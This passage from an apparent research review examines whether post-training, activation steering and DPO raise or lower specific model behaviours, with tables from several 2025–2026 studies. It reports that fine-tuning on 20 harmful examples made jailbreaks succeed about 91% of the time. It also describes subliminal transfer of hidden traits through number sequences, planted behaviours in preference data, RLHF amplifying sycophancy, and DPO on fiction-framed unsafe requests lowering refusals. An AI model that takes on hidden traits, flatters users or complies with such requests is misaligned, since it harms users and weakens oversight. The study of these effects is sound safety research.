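Wrong signs and exaggerated sizes are both serious problems in the example of independent runs with 500 questions each. A difference has to exceed about 5.7 points to be significant at the 5% level. If the true change is a fall of 1 point, only about 6% of experiments will produce a significant difference. Around one in six of those will show a rise, and the average size of the reported changes will be about seven times the true size. A researcher who tested many domains and kept only the significant results could therefore collect large changes,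 some with the wrong sign.

### Gains and losses within one score

A test score can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts newly wrong and newly right answers separately. The researchers argue that remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. Their study covers nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after training, and about 100 subject tests.

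Some of these flips are just luck. Two models that guess at random on questions with two options will appear to show a loss on 25% of the questions and a gain on another 25%. For questions with k options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of lucky flips in each direction as:

(1 − accuracy before) × (1 − accuracy after) ÷ (k − 1)

They subtract this from both counts, so gains minus losses still equals the ordinary change in accuracy, except where a count would have fallen below zero and they set it to zero.

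The table shows some of their results for instruction tuning, the post-training that turns a base model (one that has only been pretrained) into an assistant. The last column is gains minus losses.

| Model | Category | Lost | Gained | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Liberal arts | 5.3% | 5.6% | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Knowledge | 6.8% | 13.3% | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Knowledge | 23.4% | 5.1% | −18.3 |
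| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Logic | 17.2% | 6.6% | −10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Logic | 6.9% | 11.5% | +4.6 |

In liberal arts, the correctness of about 11% of the 14B model's answers changed, beyond what chance would explain, but the score hardly changed. Over repeated tests, the standard deviations were 0.4 points for the losses and 0.9 for the gains, so the sign of a 0.3-point net change is unreliable. A forecast of size is also ambiguous here, because a prediction of a large effect would be right about the number of changed answers but wrong about the score.

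The knowledge and logic results are less likely to be noise. Knowledge improved in the 3B model and declined sharply in the 14B model of the same family. Among the coding models, logic declined in the small model and improved in the larger one. The 3B model's knowledge gain is only about twice the variation between repeated tests, but the other three changes are many times that variation.

Prompting may explain some of these changes. Harmon and colleagues gave the base models worked examples to show the answer format, but gave the instruction-tuned models only instructions. They report that base models specialised in coding or maths seemed to have forgotten much more when tested without worked examples, largely because they answered in the wrong format. So the direction of a change can depend on how well each prompt suits its model.

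The results for LIMO, a maths dataset, make direction look even less predictable. Training on it lowered nearly every score in the STS experiments, which used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. But when Harmon and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on LIMO, gains exceeded losses in all ten categories. Knowledge rose by 9.1 points and science and technology by 4.9. The two studies used different tests and training runs, so model size may not be the reason, but a prediction of losses based on the smaller models would have been wrong in every category.

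### One recipe on seven models

Those comparisons mix differences between models with differences in how developers trained them. *CapTrack* offers a cleaner test because Thede and colleagues trained seven models on the same data with the same settings. Each SFT run used about 60,000 examples, half from the target field and half general.

The clearest reversals came from two medical tests. In one, the model decides whether a statement gives strong advice, weak advice or none. In the other, it identifies the kind of causal relationship a passage describes. The table gives the change relative to each original model's score.

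| Model | Health advice, after SFT | Causal claims, after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | +140.3% | −44.7% |
| Llama 8B | −33.8% | +14.3% |
| Qwen 80B | +7.5% | +4.0% |
| Qwen 14B | +1.6% | −17.1% |
| Qwen 4B | −10.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 12B | +4.0% | +60.6% |
| Gemma 4B | +3.6% | +175.0% |

The same recipe improved the larger Llama model and harmed the smaller one on the first test, and did the opposite on the second. Both tests were in the field the training was meant to improve, where a forecaster would have had good reason to predict a rise. An extra round of training could also reverse the result. When Thede and colleagues applied DPO to the Llama 8B model after SFT, its health advice score went from 33.8% below the original to 35.3% above it.

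Relative changes exaggerate movements from a low starting point. Gemma 4B's score on causal claims rose by 350% after SFT, which is possible only if it started below 23%. Random guessing among the four answers would score about 25%, so the original model may have had trouble with the answer format. Thede and colleagues report repeating the tests but not the training, so some of the reversals may not recur if the training data were shuffled differently.

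General abilities were much more consistent in direction. After SFT on the legal data, the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families all, on average, became worse at following instructions, covered fewer of the expected points in their answers and used less formatting. The drops varied widely in size. Coverage fell by 0.9% and formatting by 6.9% for Qwen, compared with 14.1% and 41.3% for Llama and 18.5% and 46.5% for Gemma. These results are averages over models of different sizes within each family, so they could hide some exceptions.

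The change in one ability was a poor predictor of the change in another. Across all the models and types of training, the median absolute correlation between the changes in two abilities was only 0.21. A developer who finds that a model has become worse at following instructions therefore can't safely assume that its reasoning has also become worse.

### When direction is easier to predict

Direction is not always harder to predict than size, as the general abilities in *CapTrack* show. Coverage fell in all three families, so a prediction of decline would have been right for each, but predicting that one would fall twenty times as far as another would have required much more information.

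Harmon and colleagues' results for instruction tuning contain a similar case. Scores on their "culture" category, which consists of one test about sports and one about film recommendations, fell by between 3.8 and 21.4 points in all nine models. Multiple-choice maths scores rose in all nine, by between 5.5 and 14.9 points.

Direction is easier to predict when the training data directly demonstrates the behaviour. Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 20 examples of harmful requests with harmful answers, and the share of other harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.24% to 90.95%. Most people would have predicted an increase, but it is less obvious that adding more than ten times as many harmless examples would lower the share only to 90.48%.

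When a score starts close to its minimum or maximum, there is little doubt about which way it will move. The Llama 3.1 8B base model solved only about 4% of the open-ended maths problems that Harmon and colleagues gave it, so its score could fall by at most about 4 points. After instruction tuning, it rose by about 10 points.

In simpler models, a mathematical estimate can get the order and direction of effects right but the size wrong. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested influence functions on logistic regression, a basic classification method. For each of five datasets, they chose 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They used influence functions to estimate the effect of removing each group, then retrained the model without it to find the true effect.

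The estimates ranked the effects very well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. They usually had the right sign, but most were too small, often by a wide margin. One reason is that removing one of several similar examples does little while the others remain, so adding up the individual effects underestimates the effect of removing the whole group. This kind of error shrinks the estimates without necessarily changing their order or sign.

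Koh and colleagues show that this does not always happen, using artificial data for which the influence estimate had the opposite sign to a more accurate approximation. They leave open whether their findings hold for neural networks, and later experiments on larger networks are not encouraging. Retraining a logistic regression leads back to its single best solution, whereas retraining a neural network can lead to many different solutions.

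Even with a simple model, whether training examples helped or hurt depended on the test. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by paid contributors, Koh and colleagues found that some contributors' examples improved results on certain genres of text and worsened them on others.

### How to score a signed forecast

The share of signs predicted correctly means little without a baseline. Suppose 80 of 100 changes are falls and 20 are rises. The majority-sign baseline, which always predicts a fall, gets 80 right. A method that correctly identifies 66 of the falls and 14 of the rises also gets 80 right, but it can partly distinguish rises from falls. The average of its accuracy on falls (82.5%) and on rises (70%) is about 76%, compared with 50% for the baseline. Researchers should report both overall accuracy and this average, because a method can improve the average by predicting more rises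 while becoming less accurate overall.

The baseline should come from data that was available before the test, because anyone who knows that most of the scores in the test fell already knows part of the outcome. The LIMO results show how badly a baseline from one group of models can fail on another.

Forecasters should also name the test, the prompt format and the point in training before they see any results. Otherwise they can too easily find a version of the test on which the prediction was right.

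The direction of a change is worth predicting only if the change is larger than the noise. A simple rule is to calculate a 95% confidence interval for each change and record a rise if the whole interval is above zero, a fall if the whole interval is below zero, and "no clear change" otherwise. A very large test can detect changes too small to matter, so researchers should also set a minimum size in advance, such as 2 points.

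The interval should cover variation in training as well as testing. Asking the same trained model more questions gives a more precise measurement of that model, but doesn't show whether another run on the same data would produce a change in the same direction. Researchers can find out by training several copies with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. They should also judge how much evidence they have by the number of training runs, not the number of domains. Fourteen subject scores from one run are not independent, because a single problem with the answer format could lower all of them.

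Forecasters should also be able to answer "no clear change", which is more accurate than guessing the sign when the gains and losses in a domain nearly cancel out. With three possible answers, the baseline is the most common one, which will often be "no clear change".

Researchers need to report how often a method predicts a direction at all, since a method that predicts only the easy cases can look accurate. Suppose a method predicts a direction for 30 of 60 clear changes and gets 27 right. Its 90% accuracy is impressive if those 30 changes are 15 rises and 15 falls, but if 27 are falls, always predicting a fall would have done just as well.

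## An experiment that forecasts size and direction separately

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) studies steering rather than training, but its data suit a test of direction better than the LIMO results, where nearly every score fell. The researchers measured thousands of pairs of behaviours, and rises and falls were about equally common among the effects they forecast.

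### How the researchers measured side effects

The 67 behaviours include asking clarifying questions, giving examples, writing tests for code and refusing borderline requests. Ong and colleagues measured them in Google's Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

To make a steering vector for a behaviour, they took about 50 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair expressed the behaviour and the other suppressed it, and the average difference between the model's activations on the two gave the vector. They then added it at a single layer (one of the model's successive processing stages) near the middle of the model:

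new activations = old activations + strength × usual length of the activations × steering vector

A negative strength suppresses the behaviour. Very strong steering garbles the text, so for each behaviour the researchers found the widest range of strengths that kept the text coherent and used five evenly spaced values from it.

The 96 test prompts came from six sets of 16: ambiguous requests, coding problems, questions about a document, emotional conversations, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. A behaviour can only change on prompts where it has a chance to appear. For example, a model has no reason to refuse when asked to fix a sorting function. Each model produced about 128,000 responses, four per prompt at each strength. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every response for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

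For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased. The effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B is then:

effect of A on B = average slope of B's scores × width of A's range of strengths

For example, if the strengths run from −0.02 to 0.02 and B's score rises by an average of 6 points per unit of strength, the effect is 6 × 0.04 = +0.24 points. These effects fill a table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each affected one.

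Steering did not always work. Ong and colleagues counted a behaviour as steerable only if its vector significantly changed that behaviour's own score in the intended direction, but they measured side effects on all 67 behaviours, steerable or not. That left 3,432 pairs to test in each Gemma model and 3,102 in Qwen. Even if steering had no side effects, 3,432 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about 170 false alarms. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects below 5%.

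| Model | Steerable behaviours | Pairs with a significant effect | Median size of those effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 52 | 33% | 0.20 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 | 49% | 0.25 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 50% | 0.25 points |

Steering one behaviour changed between 22 and 33 others on average. Some changes were large. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points. In a small control experiment, random vectors moved scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength.

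The signs of the largest effects are very reliable. When Ong and colleagues split the prompts in half and measured every effect on each half, at least 99% of the 100 largest effects in each half had the same sign in the other.

It is less certain that the scores measure the behaviours they are named after. A second language model ranked responses much as the first did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would be an identical order and 0 no relation). But when one of the researchers rated responses for 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement with the judge reached the researchers' target for only four. Harmful-intent detection and empathy passed easily.

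A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in each table. Some vectors make a model elaborate more, which raises initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching and lowers brevity, while others do the reverse. Many side effects are therefore versions of the same change, although about half of the significant ones remain mostly intact after the researchers subtract the pattern. Safety behaviours fit the pattern differently in different models. Strictness about refusing follows it closely in Qwen but much less in the Gemma models, so a rule about refusals learned from one model may fail on another.

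### Why similarity cannot predict both effects

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among pairs in which both effects are significant, 18% to 26% have opposite signs like this, depending on the model. There are 39 such pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen, and most of them passed a stricter test of both signs at once.

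Before this study, a common way to anticipate side effects was to compare two steering vectors by their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity of A and B = (vector A · vector B) ÷ (length of A × length of B)

Swapping A and B leaves the result unchanged. If a forecaster predicts a rise based on the similarity between thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure, they must also predict a rise when the two are swapped, and one of those predictions will be wrong. Fitting a curve to past results would not help, because the curve always gives the same output for the same input. Every other symmetric measure has this problem, including the distance between two vectors and the similarity between two written descriptions.

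A symmetric method could still forecast direction well despite the asymmetry. If it always predicts either a rise or a fall, it gets exactly one of the two signs right on a pair with opposite signs. If it were perfect on all the other pairs, it would be right 87% of the time when 26% of pairs have opposite signs, and 91% when 18% do.

Cosine similarity did far worse than that limit would suggest. For behaviours that the researchers had left out when fitting the prediction, it accounted for 6% of the variation in effects in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%. Cosine similarity also failed as a safety check, because a vector's similarity to the refusal vector did not correlate positively with its measured effect on refusals. A developer therefore could not assume that a vector unlike the refusal vector would leave refusals unchanged.

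### A forecast from ordinary text

Ong and colleagues built a two-part forecaster that treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. They trained it only on responses written without steering, between 1,288 and 2,039 per model.

One part is a probe for each behaviour, a list of weights with one for each number in the activations four or five layers after the steering layer. The probe's inner product with those activations estimates the judge's score for that behaviour. The other part is a linear map that predicts the activations at the later layer from those at the steering layer. The researchers fitted both by linear regression.

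To forecast a side effect, they pass the steering vector through the map and take the inner product with the probe:

predicted effect of A on B = (map × steering vector of A) · probe for B

A positive result predicts a rise, and a negative result predicts a fall. Swapping A and B now changes the calculation, because a behaviour's probe differs from its steering vector.

A made-up example with two-dimensional activations shows how the forecast can reproduce the reversal. The steering vectors are (1, 0) for thoroughness and (0.6, 0.8) for uncertainty disclosure, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. The probes are (1, −1) for thoroughness and (0.5, 0.4) for uncertainty disclosure, and the map changes nothing.

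- Steering thoroughness changes uncertainty disclosure by 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.4 = +0.5.
- Steering uncertainty disclosure changes thoroughness by 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2.

Each vector still raises its own behaviour, by 1 and 0.62.

To test the forecaster, the researchers left out one steered behaviour at a time and predicted its whole row of effects. They ranked the effects from the largest fall to the largest rise and compared the predicted ranking with the measured one. They included only behaviours that the probes could reliably recognise in ordinary text, which left 42, 37 and 46 in the three models. The table gives the average rank correlations.

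| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Best adjusted cosine similarity tested here | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Map and probe (the forecaster) | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Affected behaviour's average effect in other rows | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Probe applied to activations after real steering | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
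| Row copied from the most similar steered behaviour | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Ceiling set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecaster beat every method that needs no steered responses, but was far below the ceiling. Copying the row of a similar behaviour worked better than the forecaster, so a developer who has already measured many side effects should use those measurements. The forecaster was somewhat weaker when the researchers left out an affected behaviour instead of a steered one, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.37. On all 67 behaviours, including those the probes detected poorly, its correlations for new steered behaviours were only 0.22 to 0.30.

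Most of the error came from the probes. When Ong and colleagues steered the model and applied the probes to the actual activations, the correlations hardly improved, except in Gemma-3-12B. Knowing the exact change in activations was therefore not enough to predict the model's behaviour. Probes fitted to measured side effects instead of ordinary text reached correlations of 0.65 to 0.70 on new steered behaviours, so the activations did contain more information than the original probes extracted. A probe that recognises thorough writing may respond to features that accompany thoroughness without causing it.

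### What predicts size and what predicts direction

The size of a side effect depends mainly on which behaviour it affects. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear policy explanations raised initiative by 1.09 points, steering towards secure code raised it by 0.92, and steering towards minimal answers lowered it by 0.90. Initiative is evidently sensitive to steering, but that sensitivity does not determine whether it will rise or fall.

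Across the three models, the affected behaviour accounted for 45%, 34% and 49% of the variation in size, while the steered behaviour accounted for 8%, 15% and 5%. Together they accounted for about half. The rest depended on the particular combination of the two behaviours or was noise.

A simple average therefore identifies the largest effects better than the forecaster does. For each steered behaviour, the researchers picked the five others with the largest predicted changes and checked how many of these changes were among the largest tenth of measured effects. The share was 42% to 54% when they predicted each behaviour's change from its average change when other behaviours were steered, and 25% to 34% when they used the forecaster. Random picks would get about 10%. But the average can only be calculated after someone has steered many other behaviours and measured the results.

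The direction of an effect depends on the pair. To test the forecasts of direction, Ong and colleagues took the 10% of effects that the forecaster predicted would be largest and counted how often it got the sign right. It did so 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models, compared with 50% to 58% for the majority-sign baseline.

| Signs predicted correctly | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
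|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster, on its top tenth | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| Cosine similarity, on its own top tenth | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Forecaster, on effects in its top tenth that really were large | 90% | 97% | 91% |

The last row counts only effects that were also among the largest tenth when measured. Accuracy is much higher there, partly because the signs of small effects are harder to predict and to measure. But a developer can't pick out these effects before steering, so 68% to 78% is the fairer guide to how often a prediction from the top tenth will be right. The forecaster's top tenth also contained only about a fifth of the large effects. Widening the selection to half of all effects caught 62% to 69% of the large ones, with 85% to 88% of their signs correct.

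Cosine similarity predicted signs almost as well as the forecaster, which led by 1 to 4 percentage points. The confidence interval for the difference included zero in every model. The experiment therefore shows that steering vectors contain information about direction. It does not show that the map and probes extract more of that information than a plain comparison of vectors. The forecaster has a clearer advantage in ordering the effects, and it also works for behaviours that have a probe but no working steering vector.

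The results for safety are weaker. On ten safety behaviours, the forecaster's rank correlations were 0.11 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.07 in Qwen, lower than the 0.13 and 0.18 from the simple average. The forecaster did better than the simple average on a core group of four behaviours, but a ranking of four items is a very noisy test.

### Evidence that training can act like steering

These findings would apply to training if a training run changed a model in roughly the way a steering vector does. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data with no visible connection to it, provides some evidence that this can happen. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that might refer to cats, then trained a "student", a fresh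 copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the sequences. Qwen2.5-7B named the cat as its favourite animal 2% of the time before training and about 68% of the time afterwards, averaged over six runs.

The researchers computed one vector for the teacher and one for the student. The teacher's was the average change in activations caused by the instruction to love cats, and the student's was the average change caused by training. As training went on, the student's vector came to point the same way as the teacher's. Adding the student's vector to the untrained model made it favour cats, and undoing the student's shift along that vector removed more than half of the preference. When they removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

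Steering also predicted which traits would transfer to the student in training. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues compared how strongly each teacher vector worked for steering with how often the trained student named that animal. The correlation was 0.75 in Qwen. Four animals whose vectors had no steering effect did not transfer.

They then replaced the instruction with a steering vector, such as one that makes a model talk like a pirate or write concisely. Students trained on number sequences from these steered teachers learned the vector, even when it was random. The students' behaviour on ordinary questions changed mainly when the vector also worked for steering.

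Other kinds of training have also produced steering-like changes. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Gemma model to choose risky options in made-up scenarios, after which it also described itself as risk-taking. The fine-tuning mostly shifted the model's activations along a single line, and adding a fixed vector trained for the purpose had much the same effect. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning improved maths scores nearly as much as training all the parameters, for almost every combination of model and dataset.

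### Limits of inferring training effects from steering

Most of this evidence comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. When Blank and colleagues used full fine-tuning instead, none of the three models they tried picked up an animal preference from the number sequences. Students of steered teachers still learned the vector, but less strongly and less consistently. The optimizer also affected the result, as students picked up the cat preference when trained with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, even when both reached a similar training loss.

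*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect even more fragile. It was strongest at an intermediate number of added parameters and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% without a system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

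A steering vector adds the same amount whatever the prompt, whereas a change in a weight adds an amount that depends on the activation it multiplies. If training raises a weight by 0.1, the change adds 0.2 when the activation is 2 and subtracts 0.2 when it is −2. One training run can therefore increase a behaviour on some prompts and decrease it on others. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that small changes to parameters and small shifts in activations can have nearly the same effect on a layer. The paper's trained shifts came within 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average, but they could vary with the input, unlike the fixed vectors in the steering table.

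Even when training amounts to a fixed vector, it may not be the vector a researcher would guess. Wang and colleagues trained models to work out which function or city a code name stood for. The learned vectors had little similarity to the difference between the activations for the real name and the code name, which would be the obvious guess. For one function, they also differed appreciably between training runs. The steering table uses vectors computed from differences in activations, so its row for a behaviour may not describe a model that learned the same behaviour through training.

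Steering and training can have different side effects even when they have the same goal. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, used both to make a small Gemma model bring a given concept into its answers, and scored the results from 0 to 2. Steering with a difference of activations raised the concept score by 0.31 and lowered fluency by 0.26. Training with LoRA raised the concept score by 1.08 and lowered fluency by only 0.03. Steering lowered the answers' relevance to the question by 0.27, and LoRA lowered it by 0.30. Both methods lowered fluency and relevance, so the comparison shows a difference in size but gives little evidence about whether steering and training would agree on the direction of less predictable side effects.

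*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) has the nearest equivalent of the steering table for training. It measures how training on data from a teacher with one preference changes a student's other preferences. Early in training, students' colour preferences changed in broadly similar ways whichever colour the teacher preferred. In particular, blue, which started with 88.5% of the probability among 30 colours, became less likely. Later changes were more specific to the teacher's colour. Students of teachers that preferred red, crimson, scarlet or vermilion could at first move towards that colour and later settle on a related one. A forecast made from a single steering vector would have missed that later shift. Colours are also alternative answers to one question, so a rise in one forces a fall in others, which is not true of behaviours such as thoroughness and initiative.

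None of these studies checks whether the signs in a steering table match the side effects of training. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) notes a related gap in its own experiments, which did not compare models steered to be brief with models trained to be brief. A direct test would steer one copy of a model and train another towards the same behaviours, score both on the same list, and compare how often the signs agree with a majority-sign baseline. Some of the material already exists. Blank and colleagues trained students of a teacher steered to be concise, and Ong and colleagues measured the side effects of steering towards minimal answers, both using Qwen2.5-7B. Scoring those students on the other 66 behaviours would be an easy first step.

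## Reading direction from preference data

Steering forecasts require inferring the direction of a change from a model's activations. Direction is easier to infer from preference data, because each pair identifies the response DPO will favour. If the chosen responses contain more apologies than the rejected ones, the natural forecast is that the trained model will apologise more.

In preference data, the rejected response is the reference response, which a forecaster compares with the training answer to decide which way that answer pushes the model. SFT data has no built-in reference response because each prompt comes with only one answer.

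### Reweighting the starting model

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, turned this idea into a forecasting method. The work comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. It starts from the usual goal of preference training, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the starting model. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and β sets the penalty for moving away, the ideal result is:

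trained probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing by the total gives probabilities that add up to 1. DPO is designed to produce the same result, but with rewards inferred from the preference pairs.

Suppose a model refuses a request 80% of the time and complies 20% of the time. Compliance has a reward of 1, refusal has a reward of 0, and β is 1. The weighted values are 0.2 × e¹ ≈ 0.54 for compliance and 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.80 for refusal, so compliance rises to 0.54 ÷ 1.34, or about 40%. If compliance had a reward of −1 instead, it would fall to about 8%.

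Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of contributions from separate concepts, such as politeness or compliance:

log(trained probability) = log(starting probability) + (sum of concept scores) ÷ β + constant

A concept that is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones probably has a positive score, so it is forecast to rise, even if nobody meant to reward it. This assumes that the concepts are independent. If the chosen responses are both friendlier and longer, the pairs may not show which trait led to the preference.

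Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition for a rise from the same reweighting formula. For a behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't, with a starting rate of p:

change in rate = p × (1 − p) × (average weight with the behaviour − average weight without it) ÷ average weight

The weight of a response is exp(r ÷ β), and the averages cover responses from the starting model. In the refusal example, the change in compliance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.72 − 1) ÷ 1.34, or about +20 percentage points. All the other terms in the formula are positive, so the sign of the difference in brackets determines the direction of the change.

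The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never shows a behaviour, so training will hardly change that behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues saw this when they tried to plant behaviours such as mentioning goblins in unrelated answers. With their normal DPO settings, adding a behaviour to about 5% of the preference pairs was not enough, so they also had to add it to about 5% of the SFT answers.

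Light training increases a behaviour if responses that show it have a higher average reward than those that don't. Shapira and colleagues point out that stronger training can reverse this, because a few responses with very high rewards dominate the average weight. Suppose responses without flattery all have a reward of 0, while 95% of flattering responses have a reward of −1 and 5% have a reward of 5. The average reward for flattery is −0.7, so light training reduces it. But with stronger training, at β = 1, the average weight for flattery is about 7.8, compared with 1 for the other responses, so flattery increases.

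### From preference pairs to a signed forecast

Bhalla and colleagues applied their method to Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's separate SFT data and trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the resulting model. The forecast then takes five steps.

1. They group SAE features that tend to be active on the same texts, because a single feature is often too narrow to describe a behaviour. This gave 814 feature groups.
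2. They group the preference pairs by content. For each pair, they add up how often each feature group is active in the two responses together, and put pairs with similar totals in the same topic group. This gave 512 topic groups.
3. They compare the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. A feature scores +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The average over a feature group is the pair's score for that group.
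4. They subtract the average score in the rest of the dataset from the average score in the topic group.
5. They repeat the calculation on the odd-numbered and even-numbered rows of the dataset and keep only effects with the same sign in both halves.

The second step groups pairs by content and deliberately ignores which response was chosen. Grouping them by the difference between chosen and rejected responses would have guaranteed that each group showed a difference. Grouping by content puts violent stories together whether the chosen response is the story or a refusal to write it, and the labels then determine the direction of the predicted change.

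The table gives an invented example of the third step, using four features related to refusal. Each percentage is the share of tokens on which the feature is active.

| Feature | Chosen response | Rejected response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologies | 0% | 4% | −1 |
| Statements of inability | 0% | 3% | −1 |
| Warnings | 2% | 3% | 0 |
| Suggested alternatives | 0.5% | 2% | −1 |

The score for this pair is −3 ÷ 4 = −0.75. Suppose the average score is −0.30 for all pairs about crime stories and −0.02 for the rest of the dataset. The effect is −0.30 − (−0.02) = −0.28. If the two halves of the data give −0.31 and −0.25, the signs agree and the effect passes the check. The forecast is that the model will refuse fewer requests for crime stories.

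Subtracting the average score for the rest of the dataset removes general differences between chosen and rejected responses. For example, longer chosen responses may give many features more chances to appear. But after subtraction, a negative effect can mean that a behaviour is encouraged less in one topic group than elsewhere, rather than that it will fall. Suppose the average score for bold text is +0.10 in one topic group and +0.25 elsewhere. The effect is −0.15, although the chosen responses use more bold text in both places and training will probably increase it in both. To predict whether a behaviour will rise or fall, a forecaster also needs the average before subtraction.

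Matching signs in the two halves are weak evidence by themselves, because pure noise would match about half the time, and 814 feature groups and 512 topic groups give more than 400,000 combinations to test. The researchers therefore rank each surviving effect by the smaller of its results in the two halves, which favours effects that are large in both. Agreement between the halves still shows only that a pattern runs through the dataset, not that a model will learn it.

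A second version of the method starts from the prompts. It groups features that are active on similar prompts, selects the prompts where a group is most active, and compares the chosen-minus-rejected differences on those prompts with the differences in the rest of the data. This version can make narrow forecasts, such as that the model will praise the user more when answering physics questions.

### How well the forecasts matched

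To test the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues trained the Llama model on the Dolci pairs with DPO. They sampled the model's responses to Dolci prompts before and after training and measured the change in each feature group. The squared correlation (R²) between the forecast and measured changes was 0.9 for the dataset-wide version and 0.58 for the prompt-specific version, equivalent to correlations of about 0.95 and 0.76.

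The researchers think the prompt-specific forecasts did worse because many prompt groups are rare. A group often makes up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

These results are better evidence about direction than the STS correlations, which used only the size of each change. Here both the forecasts and the measured changes have signs, so a method that predicted sizes perfectly but guessed the signs at random would have a correlation near zero.

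However, the researchers do not report how often the predicted sign was right, and R² does not measure this. Suppose the forecasts for four feature groups are −2, −1, +1 and +2, and the measured changes are +1, +2, +4 and +5. The points lie on a straight line, so R² is 1, but half of the predicted signs are wrong. A few very large changes can also produce a high R² even if the predicted signs of many small changes are wrong.

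The test prompts came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the results show that the method can forecast changes on familiar kinds of request, but not whether it would predict a side effect on an unrelated topic. The researchers also used SAE features both to make the forecasts and to measure the outcomes, so both would omit any behaviour that the features miss.

The planted behaviours test the method against a known answer. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the pipeline identified the goblin examples, which had led the model to mention goblins in about half of its responses. This tests the method's ability to find a pattern in the data more than its ability to predict direction, because the researchers had planted the goblins in the chosen responses.

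### A fall in refusals after DPO

The dataset-wide forecast identified refusal as one of the concepts that DPO on Dolci would change. In some topic groups, the chosen responses complied with unsafe requests that the rejected responses refused. Many of these requests used fiction as an excuse. One prompt describes a world without ethics and asks the model, playing a rogue AI, to find a dealer for a certain substance.

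Refusals fell, as predicted. Bhalla and colleagues measured this on public safety tests, including HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which contain harmful requests and attempts to trick models into answering them. The safety score in the table is an average over these tests, and the best possible score is 1. Each cell gives the values before and after DPO.

| Model | Safety score | Harmful responses | Compliance with harmless requests |
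|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.849 → 0.758 | 15.7% → 21.7% | 88.8% → 98.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.874 → 0.830 | 12.0% → 13.2% | 89.6% → 98.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.904 → 0.815 | 9.0% → 14.3% | 90.0% → 100% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.911 → 0.775 | 7.4% → 19.7% | 88.4% → 97.6% |

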